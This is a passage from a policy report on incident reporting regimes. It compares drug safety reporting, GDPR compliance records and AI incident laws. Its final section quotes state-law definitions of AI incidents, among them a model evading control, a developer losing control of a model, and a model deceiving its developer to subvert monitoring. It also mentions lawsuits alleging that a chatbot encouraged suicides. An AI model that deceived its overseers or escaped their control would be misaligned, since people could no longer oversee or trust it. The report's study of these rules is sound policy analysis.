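Even replacing one version of the format with the next has been slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the current version, E2B(R3), in February 2014 but did not accept reports on marketed medicines in that format until January 2024. It planned a two-year transition and later extended it by six months, so the format became compulsory on 1 October 2026 for companies that transmit directly from their own databases. The changes were modest. For example, companies now judge seriousness for each event instead of for the whole case, and they embed attachments in the report (FDA, *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports*, 2026).

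### One report from patient to regulator

Suppose a 72-year-old woman in Lyon starts taking a new blood-pressure tablet, and three weeks later her skin turns yellow. A hospital admits her with a liver injury, and her daughter calls the manufacturer.

The employee who takes the call first checks for a suspected reaction, a suspected medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets these four as the minimum for a report to any regulator. An age or initials can be enough to identify the patient. If the daughter hangs up before saying which tablet it was, the company has no report to file yet, but it must try to find out.

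Next the employee decides whether the reaction is serious. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, leaves a lasting disability or causes a birth defect. Other important medical events also count if they could lead to one of those outcomes. The woman is in hospital, so her case counts as serious.

A reaction is unexpected if the product's official information does not mention it, or if it is more severe or more specific than described there. A company that cannot decide must treat the reaction as unexpected. A known reaction that kills the patient also counts as unexpected unless the product information mentions deaths. An employee can usually decide whether a reaction is unexpected using the caller's account and a copy of the product information.

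US rules require a company to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Companies include other reactions in periodic reports, which are due quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that. In the EU, companies have 15 days to report any serious reaction, whether or not the product information mentions it, and 90 days to report non-serious reactions that occur in Europe. The EU rule produces more reports, but companies don't have to judge whether a serious reaction is unexpected before reporting it.

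The daughter never has to prove that the tablet caused the injury. EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) tells patients to report even if the cause is unclear or the leaflet already lists the effect. Under the ICH guideline, companies likewise treat a reaction as suspected when someone volunteers a report, even if the caller says nothing about cause. The main exception is for events in organised studies, which record every illness that participants have. According to the eCFR, American rules for medicines sold without an approved application require a 15-day report of such an event only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

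This low threshold makes sense because one case rarely shows what caused an illness. The woman might have hepatitis, gallstones or a reaction to another medicine. A regulator with forty similar cases can look for what they have in common. A wrong report also does little harm, since it does not accuse the patient of anything. Article 73 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires the provider to judge the cause before reporting.

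The company then codes the report. A trained employee replaces "went yellow" with the MedDRA term for jaundice, so that one search finds both this patient and the patient whose doctor wrote "icterus". The company sends the file to EudraVigilance, which forwards it to the French authority.

The hospital doctor may report the same case to the French authority, and a journal may publish it, so one patient can produce several reports. Software compares details such as age, sex, dates and medicines to flag likely duplicates, which staff then check. EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025 and created 106,666 merged reports. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes how some companies created more duplicates by downloading reports from the database, tidying them and sending them back with no new facts.

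The last step is follow-up. The company asks the hospital about the woman's liver test results, her other medicines and whether she recovered after she stopped taking the tablet. Recovery would make the tablet a more likely cause, and a relapse after restarting it would be stronger evidence. Under American rules, new information starts another 15-day deadline. Follow-ups make up a large share of reports. By the end of 2025, EudraVigilance held 31.3 million reports about 17.9 million cases.

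### Finding a signal

A signal is a pattern in the reports that suggests a new or changed risk and should be investigated. Nobody can read 1.77 million reports a year looking for patterns, so regulators start with a calculation. The simplest version, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it. Here is an invented example.

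| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tablet | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

Liver injury makes up 40 / 1,000, or 4%, of the new tablet's reports and 2,000 / 200,000, or 1%, of the reports for everything else, a ratio of 4. In 2001 Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis proposed a rule of thumb for when to investigate: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The tablet meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 89. EMA uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, which divides 40 / 960 by 2,000 / 198,000 and gives 4.1.

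A ratio of 4 does not mean that the tablet makes liver injury four times as likely. The table does not show how many people took the tablet, so the 40 reports could come from ten thousand users or ten million. An AI authority that received incident reports without usage figures would have the same problem. The ratio also does not show that the tablet causes liver injury, since doctors might prefer it for patients who already have weak livers.

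The ratio can also change when nothing about the tablet has changed. Suppose newspapers cover one liver death, and 60 more users report liver trouble. Liver injury now accounts for 100 of the tablet's 1,060 reports, and the ratio rises to 9.4. Or suppose the database also contains an old drug well known for damaging the liver, with 6,000 liver reports out of 10,000. Adding it to the other medicines raises their share to 8,000 / 210,000, or 3.8%, and the original ratio of 4 falls to about 1.05. The signal disappears, an effect that *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls masking. Researchers who use these methods therefore treat the results as exploratory, as *Comparative Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Reactions Associated with Remdesivir and Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir* does with two COVID-19 treatments.

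In 2025 EMA and national authorities generated 14,555 statistical printouts covering 2,799 substances. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, about two-thirds of them from the database and most of the others from medical journals. They closed 74% as unfounded and passed 33, or about 3%, to the expert committee. National authorities sent the committee another 27. Of these 60 signals, the committee considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and was still assessing 21 at the end of the year. The signals ranged from eyelash growth in people taking the cancer drug afatinib to hospital admissions among older people who had received a live chikungunya vaccine. The vaccine signal led to a full EU review.

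Regulators also asked companies to search the shared database. Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies sent in 61 signals from these searches. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one, and the EU has now dropped the requirement to send such notifications. Central monitoring of the medical literature has worked. Since 2015, EMA has read the literature on companies' behalf for certain substances, so that manufacturers of the same generic medicine do not each file the same published case.

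### How many reactions go unreported

The best-known estimate comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). They searched for every study that had counted reactions intensively in a group of patients and compared that count with the number reported to the official system, and found 37 studies from 12 countries. A median of 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

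Serious reactions also went largely unreported. In five general-practice studies that allowed the comparison, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was still 95% for serious reactions. Nineteen studies of a specific severe reaction to a specific drug had a median rate of 85%. The review pooled studies with very different methods. Some of the missing reports concerned familiar side effects, and regulators would have learned nothing new from them, so the figures for specific severe reactions are more worrying.

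Later work shows that the reporting rate varies widely. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared reports in the FDA's database with the number of known reactions expected from how often doctors prescribed each drug. The database contained between 0.01% and 44% of the expected reactions to statins, which lower cholesterol. For some biological drugs the figure was above 100%, which shows how rough the expected numbers are. In Canada, only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin that is usually a reaction to a medicine, reached the national programme over six years. By contrast, an Australian hospital reported 71.6% of severe skin reaction cases among 81 patients, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

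Active monitoring finds more drug reactions than voluntary reporting does. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, a Chinese study, compared the two methods for cancer drugs. Over the same period, active monitoring found 160 reactions and voluntary reporting found 50. Most of the difference was in mild reactions. For severe reactions, the counts were 20 and 15.

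Many doctors do not know that they should report adverse drug reactions. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys of German general practitioners in which 43% knew of their professional duty to report and 16.6% had reported a reaction within a year. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review, updates a 2009 finding that knowledge and attitudes are strongly related to under-reporting.

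If all reactions were equally likely to go unreported, the ratio in the liver example would stay the same, since 94% of both columns would be missing, but it would take more patients to detect. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. Graeff and colleagues compared 2,022 voluntary German reports from 2017 with 2,215 reactions that trained staff recorded in four emergency departments. People aged 80 or over made up 27.3% of the emergency cases but only 10.8% of the voluntary reports. The median number of medicines listed was seven in the emergency cases and two in the voluntary reports, partly because the voluntary form does not require a full list. Voluntary reports often concerned new drugs and drugs in the news, while the emergency staff more often suspected drugs that act on the brain. In the United States, the FDA found lower reporting in counties with more rural residents, more children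 and more people with limited English, although the number of prescriptions per resident made no difference.

Even incomplete reports have been enough to get many drugs withdrawn from sale. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that anecdotal reports were the supporting evidence in 72% of withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the decades.

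### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows which dangers such reports can miss. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for arthritis and pain, and Merck sold it as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. More than 80 million people took it.

In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so its results could not rule this out. The FDA added the finding to the drug's label in 2002. In September 2004 a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon settled the question. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month.

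A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx for a year would have expected 0.75 such events, against 0.39 without the drug, a difference too small for any one doctor to notice. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so most doctors who saw one had no reason to suspect a painkiller or to report it. Any reports that regulators did receive looked normal for patients of that age, and regulators could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many people were taking the drug. A few cases were enough to raise suspicion about thalidomide because the injury it caused was so rare, whereas Vioxx roughly doubled the rate of one of the most common causes of death.

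David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it applies relative risks from trials to national use of the drug. Their own study compared people who took different painkillers, using the medical records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group, so it did not depend on anyone filing a report.

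### What Sentinel added

In 2007, Congress made that approach routine by requiring the FDA to gain access to the health records of 25 million people by 2010 and 100 million by 2012. The FDA ran a pilot from 2009 and launched the full Sentinel System in 2016, nine years after the law.

In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in the same layout. When the FDA has a question, it sends every partner the same program. The program counts, for instance, how many people started a drug, how many started an alternative, and how many in each group later went to hospital with a heart attack. The partners return summary counts rather than patients' records. These counts provide the number of users and a comparison group, which voluntary reports lack.

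An early test involved dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. The FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the standard drug since the 1950s. But doctors already knew that warfarin causes bleeding and rarely reported it. The FDA's pilot found that new users of dabigatran were hospitalized for bleeding no more often than new users of warfarin. A larger FDA study of Medicare patients in 2014 found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin, but more in the stomach and gut.

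Sentinel also has limits. Insurers record diagnoses for billing, and their data often omit smoking, weight and medicines bought without a prescription. Sentinel is mostly a way to test an existing suspicion, which often comes from a report. *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Essentials* (2025) describes FDA reviewers weighing reports together with several other sources. EMA has a comparable network of health records, DARWIN EU.

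### What it costs and who is responsible

The FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Experience Reporting* (2026), a notice required by paperwork law, estimates that reporting takes companies about 28 million hours a year. The FDA estimates that 682 companies send 1.25 million 15-day reports a year, or about 1,800 each, and that each report takes an hour to file. It puts record-keeping at 16 hours per case. Record-keeping accounts for 87% of the total hours, much as monitoring and investigating account for most of the cost of banks' suspicious activity reports. The total equals the work of about 14,000 full-time employees and, at an assumed $80 an hour, would cost around $2.3 billion a year. These estimates rest on rough averages assumed by the FDA, and the same notice cut the previous estimate by 48 million hours, mainly to correct an error.

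Running the databases costs far less. The FDA received about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates, from vaccines to pet food. The seven databases that held them cost about $37 million a year to operate, or roughly $6 per report, not counting the pay of the scientists who read the reports. In March 2026 the FDA began replacing the seven databases with one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it expects to save $120 million over five years.

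In the EU each company must also have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance available to it at all times. This person must live and work in the European Economic Area, oversees the whole safety system and must have enough authority to change it. Regulators hold the person's name and contact details and can call at any hour. The company also maintains a master file that describes how its system works and where its records are, so that inspectors know where to start. Twice a year the qualified person must confirm which colleagues may use EudraVigilance, and EMA cancels any access that nobody has confirmed within a month.

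National authorities in Europe and the FDA in the United States inspect companies, comparing the reports each company received through its call centres, sales staff and partners with those it passed on. Since 1998, American rules have required even companies whose drugs have no approved application to have written procedures for handling these reports. An older guide told FDA inspectors to concentrate on the drugs most likely to cause unexpected reactions when there were too many reports to check. Since December 2025, EMA has also run an automatic check, sending every company and authority regular notices of how many of its reports arrived on time.

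Inspections can find failures that the submitted reports don't reveal. In 2012 British inspectors found that the Swiss company Roche had not assessed whether about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme should go to regulators. The reports included 15,161 deaths, many of which may have been due to the patients' illnesses. The programme's staff were in regular contact with patients but were not part of the safety system. European regulators reviewed the backlog and concluded in 2013 that it did not change the balance of benefit and risk for the medicines concerned. The revised ICH guideline, which took effect in the EU in March 2026, defines patient support programmes and covers reports from them. The FDA's electronic form now has a code for these programmes.

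## Which parts of GDPR compliance took hold?

The GDPR changed companies' behavior most where it required them to keep a record or file a report, and least where complying would have reduced their revenue. Companies now send European authorities more than 400 breach notifications a day. Yet seven years after the law took effect, most websites still did not let visitors refuse tracking as easily as accept it.

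### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive that each country had applied in its own way. The Commission predicted that a single law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year. Members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments, and the EU adopted the regulation in April 2016. Companies had two years to prepare before it applied on 25 May 2018. In a Reuters survey that month, 17 of the 24 data protection authorities that answered said they lacked the money or legal powers to carry out their GDPR duties.

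The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, but regulators took years to impose the largest ones. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million in January 2019, Luxembourg's fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and Ireland's fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion in May 2023. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €1.2 billion in fines across Europe in 2025, close to the 2024 total (*Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day*, 2026). In its full survey, the firm put the total since 2018 at €7.1 billion by January 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026).

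The EU is now revising the GDPR. A regulation that applies from April 2027 sets deadlines for cross-border cases. The Commission proposed a larger set of changes in the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, together with the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission wants to give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, limit reports to higher-risk breaches, and let people set their cookie preferences once in the browser. It expects the whole package to save at least €1 billion a year.

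None of the Digital Omnibus's GDPR changes was law in early December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and would have one reporting portal in each country instead of a single EU portal. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has a position. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and cookies. Parliament's talks have paused because of a split inside the EPP, its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation.

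### Records of processing

Article 30 requires an organisation to list every purpose for which it uses personal data. A chain of bicycle shops might have one entry for its newsletter. The entry would list the data stored (subscribers' names and email addresses), the American mailing company that sends the messages, when staff delete an address (when someone unsubscribes), and how the chain protects the list. Other entries would cover payroll, repairs and security cameras. Most companies began with spreadsheets, and firms such as OneTrust soon sold software to manage these records.

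The list is useful to the company itself because other duties depend on it. Staff who do not know which systems hold customers' addresses cannot give a customer a copy of their data on request or work out whose data a hacker took. A full inventory of a developer's AI models would be similarly useful and could prevent gaps like TD Bank's.

Few authorities have measured how well companies keep these records. The data protection authority in Lower Saxony, Germany, questioned 50 large and medium-sized companies soon after the GDPR took effect. In 2019 it rated nine as satisfactory and nine as seriously deficient, with the other 32 in between. The worst weaknesses were in technical security and impact assessments.

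The law exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their data processing, but only if the processing is occasional and low-risk. Running a monthly payroll counts as regular processing, so the exemption helped almost nobody. A separate EU package raises the limit to 1,000 employees and keeps the duty for high-risk processing. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia expected the package to take effect in summer 2026 and to change very little, since companies must still work out whether their processing is high-risk and many will want the records anyway. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a slide deck from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives an estimated saving of €66 million across all EU companies. If Roccia is right that companies will keep records even when the law no longer requires them, record-keeping has taken hold.

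### Breach notification

An organisation must notify its national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Regulators consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The organisation can report the facts in stages, so it does not have to finish its investigation within 72 hours.

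Data breaches include mistakes such as a clinic posting a test result to the wrong address or a council employee leaving an unencrypted laptop on a train. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority received 7,781 valid breach notifications, and about half concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

In the year to 27 January 2026, DLA Piper counted an average of 443 data breach notifications a day across the countries in its survey, or about 162,000 in all. The daily average rose 22% from 363 the year before and passed 400 for the first time. The firm could not identify the cause of the rise.

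Companies report so many breaches mainly because filling in the form takes little time, whereas failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue. An unreported breach may also come to light anyway, for example when someone who received another person's letter complains. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a theft of about 4,000 customers' data 22 days late. Authorities do not normally penalise unnecessary reports, so companies have incentives similar to those that lead banks to file defensive SARs. In the first months of the GDPR, the British authority received about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third concerned events that the callers did not need to report.

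Fear of the authority can also discourage reporting. Breach notifications rose only from 335 to 363 a day, and DLA Piper (2025) suggested that companies had become wary of reporting because a notification can lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. AI developers that report incidents will be in the same position, since they will be reporting on themselves and not, like banks that file SARs, on their customers.

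National totals suggest that many breaches go unreported. In 2024 the Dutch authority received more than 30,000 notifications and the French one 5,629, although France has almost four times as many people. The Dutch rate per inhabitant was therefore about 20 times the French one, and actual breaches are unlikely to differ that much. Dutch companies had to report breaches under a national law from 2016, before GDPR applied, and they probably also have a lower threshold for reporting.

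Data protection authorities do little with most breach reports. The British authority received about 14,000 in the GDPR's first year and closed more than 12,000. It required the organisation to act in about 17.5% of the closed cases, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine. A report can still be useful if it makes a company fix a fault or warn its customers, and a company may do both before it files. But data protection authorities seldom pool reports to look for patterns as drug regulators do, so they learn little from repeated reports of the same mistake, such as misdirected letters.

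The Commission's plan to limit notifications to higher-risk breaches would remove most of those letters, but it would also give companies a harder decision to make within 96 hours. Staff currently have to report a breach unless risk is unlikely, so they report doubtful cases. Under the proposal, they would have to judge how serious the risk is, often before they know who has the data.

### Impact assessments

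Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Examples include large-scale use of health data, systematic monitoring of public places, and automated decisions on matters such as credit. The organisation must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult its data protection authority, which normally has eight weeks to respond. National authorities publish lists of activities that need an assessment, and the French authority, the CNIL, offers free software that guides staff through the steps.

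The best-known success came from a customer, the Dutch justice ministry, which commissioned an assessment of Microsoft Office in 2018. Office ran on about 300,000 government computers. The assessors found that it sent Microsoft records of up to 25,000 types of event, with no adequate explanation and no way to switch this off. Microsoft then changed the software and its contract with the government, and a follow-up in 2019 found that the main desktop version no longer posed high risks. The ministry had technical experts, was a very large buyer and published the results. Few organisations that assess their own projects have such expertise or buying power, or publish their results.

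In a more ordinary failure, a Swedish school used facial recognition for three weeks in 2018 to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The municipality thought parental consent made this lawful. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, partly because it had not properly assessed the risks or consulted the authority first.

Nobody knows how common such failures are, because organisations do not have to publish their assessments and authorities usually see them only during an investigation. The person who writes an assessment often works for the team that wants the project to go ahead. AI developers who assess their own models have the same conflict of interest, although the state AI laws at least require large developers to publish summaries. The Digital Omnibus would replace the national lists with common EU lists and a common template. This would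 make it easier to decide when an assessment is required but would not improve its quality.

### Consent and access requests

Cookie pop-ups stem from two laws. The older ePrivacy Directive requires websites to get consent before storing most tracking files on a visitor's device, and the GDPR defines consent as a free, informed and active choice. Websites responded by installing consent management platforms, ready-made tools that display the pop-up and record the visitor's answer.

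*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the consent pop-ups on 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom, all of which used one of the five leading consent platforms. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimal conditions: consent was explicit, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance. In an experiment with 40 volunteers, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample is small, but the effect is large enough to explain why a website that sells advertising would leave the button out.

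Nouwens and another team repeated the measurement in a 2025 paper on about 254,000 websites in 31 countries. Consent pop-ups appeared on 67%, but only 15% met the minimal conditions, mostly because there was no option to reject. The samples differ too much for the change from 11.8% to 15% to prove progress. The researchers saw little evidence that guidance or fines had raised compliance. Differences between consent platforms accounted for 18% of the variation, and three organisations supplied 37% of the market. An authority could therefore probably fix more pop-ups by dealing with a few suppliers than by pursuing websites one by one.

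Even a website with a correct cookie pop-up may collect data after a visitor refuses. Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) trained software to click through the cookie notices of 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Among the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected the visitor's data after a refusal. The software had to guess the purpose of each cookie, so some of these cases are errors.

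The cookie rules fail even though anyone with a browser can detect violations, because researchers can check a quarter of a million sites but no authority can prosecute that many. Fines on single large firms have worked better. The CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million at the turn of 2022 because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them, and Google added a reject button across Europe within months.

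Access requests have a similar record. Anyone can ask an organisation for a free copy of their personal data, and the organisation normally has one month to reply. In three rounds between 2015 and 2019, Jacob Kröger and colleagues (2020) sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany. Depending on the round, between 15% and 53% of vendors supplied the data, and 19% to 26% could not be reached or never answered. Compliance fell between the GDPR's start in 2018 and the last round in 2019, perhaps because vendors had prepared for the deadline and then moved on to other work.

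Some companies answered requests for personal data too readily. In 2019 James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested 150 organisations. With Knerr's agreement, Pavur sent them requests in her name. Of the 83 that held data about her, about a quarter handed it over without verifying who was asking. The Council wants to make it easier to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

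### What the law cost

Before the GDPR deadline, the IAPP and the accounting firm EY estimated from a survey that the world's 500 largest companies would spend about $7.8 billion preparing. Economists have since used better data to look for effects on business.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) uses seven years of records from a large global cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American firms before and after the GDPR. European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their computation by 15% relative to the American firms. According to the researchers' model, firms behaved as if the price of data had risen by 20%. Lawmakers wanted part of this reduction, since the GDPR tells organisations to keep no more personal data than they need (a principle that will conflict with duties to keep AI logs). The records show how much data each customer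 stored, but not whether the data were personal, useful or forgotten.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the departing apps had few users, so the researchers attribute most of the harm to the loss of new apps. Their model suggests that consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run. This estimate assumes that developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successful apps. The GDPR's effect is hard to isolate because Google also tightened its rules for developers in 2018. The Play Store also serves the whole world, so there was no similar store outside the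 law's reach for comparison.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors whose code those sites load to show advertisements or count visitors. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, though not among advertising vendors. Websites may have cut vendors because they feared early enforcement, then added them again when few fines came.

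In a 2022 working paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries that were more and less exposed to European customers, before and after 2018. Exposed companies' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Frey and Presidente inferred exposure largely from trade between each industry and the EU, so they did not observe which companies handled Europeans' data. The estimate could also include the effects of anything else that hurt sellers to Europe after 2018, although their placebo tests make this less likely.

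The evidence that small firms suffered more is fairly strong, because both the profit and the vendor studies found this. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and software over millions of customers, and websites may consider a well-known vendor safer. The state AI laws should avoid most of this effect because they exempt all but a few developers. None of the four studies measures what people gained in privacy. They also cannot isolate the cost of a single duty, because companies changed their records, contracts and pop-ups at the same time.

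### Ireland and the lead authority

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European base. For Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and now Google, that country is Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, makes a binding decision.

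Two sets of complaints that noyb filed on the day the GDPR took effect show how much this procedure can slow a case. The CNIL handled the Google case alone, because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, and fined the company €50 million in less than eight months. The complaints about Facebook and Instagram went to Ireland. The Irish authority circulated its draft in October 2021, accepting Meta's main legal argument and proposing a fine of €28 million to €36 million for Facebook. Other authorities objected, the Board overruled Ireland, and in January 2023 Meta was fined €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. The case took 55 months, and the other authorities did not see a draft until about 40 months in.

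In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The Irish authority replied that such counts leave out most of its work. It reported concluding 65% of the 969 cross-border complaints it handled as lead authority between May 2018 and the end of 2021, most of them through a settlement with the person who complained. The two figures are compatible because the large investigations were slower.

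The Irish authority also argues that Irish law obliges it to hear a company fully at each stage, and that a hurried decision would fail in court. Its fines make up more than half of the European total, and most of the large ones are still under appeal. It had about 30 employees in 2014 and has about 250 now. These points explain some of the delay, but not why the Board had to raise the fines in several of the authority's largest cases. In the €1.2 billion Meta case, the Irish draft had proposed no fine at all. The authority also went to court over the Board's order to investigate Facebook and Instagram further, and the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in January 2025.

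Lawmakers have concluded that the procedure was at fault. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* reports that differences between national procedures hampered the system. According to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, the 2025 regulation requires authorities to apply the same test to decide whether a complaint is admissible. They should finish normal investigations within 15 months and simple ones within 12, with extensions for complex cases. Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* adds that the rules cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR took effect. Companies can still appeal, so a large fine in one of the first cases under the new rules may not be final until the 2030s.

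## Can AI incident reporting work?

Incident reporting can work for AI if developers have to report events that their staff can recognise the day they happen, such as a model entering a computer system without authorisation. California, New York and Illinois adopted a rule that covers a much narrower set of events. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was the first public test of that rule, and an official at the California agency that receives the reports said the breach did not qualify.

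### What counts as an incident

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, point out that the three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
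2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The laws define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
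3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition covers many more events. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death or case of serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice applies the same list to general-purpose models with systemic risk and sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the escape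 of a model's weights.

Suppose a user dies by suicide after weeks of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged the idea. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths of this kind. The state laws would not require the developer to report the death, because it never lost control of the model and one death is far below the catastrophe threshold. The EU Code would require a report if the model's involvement was reasonably likely. The developer would probably learn of the death from a relative or a journalist, much as drug companies learn of side effects from others, and would find the cause just as hard to establish.

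### Deadlines and forms

| | State laws | EU Article 73 (high-risk systems) | EU Code (general-purpose models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | California: on discovery. New York and Illinois: on a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | When the provider becomes aware of the incident | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Usual deadline | California 15 days; New York and Illinois 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
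| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Contents | California and New York: date; why the event qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use | Commission template, still in draft | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, response, root cause |
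| Later reports | California and New York: optional amendments | Complete report after an initial one | Update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

The 24-hour notice in California and New York goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police, so the office that collects incident reports may not be the first to see it.

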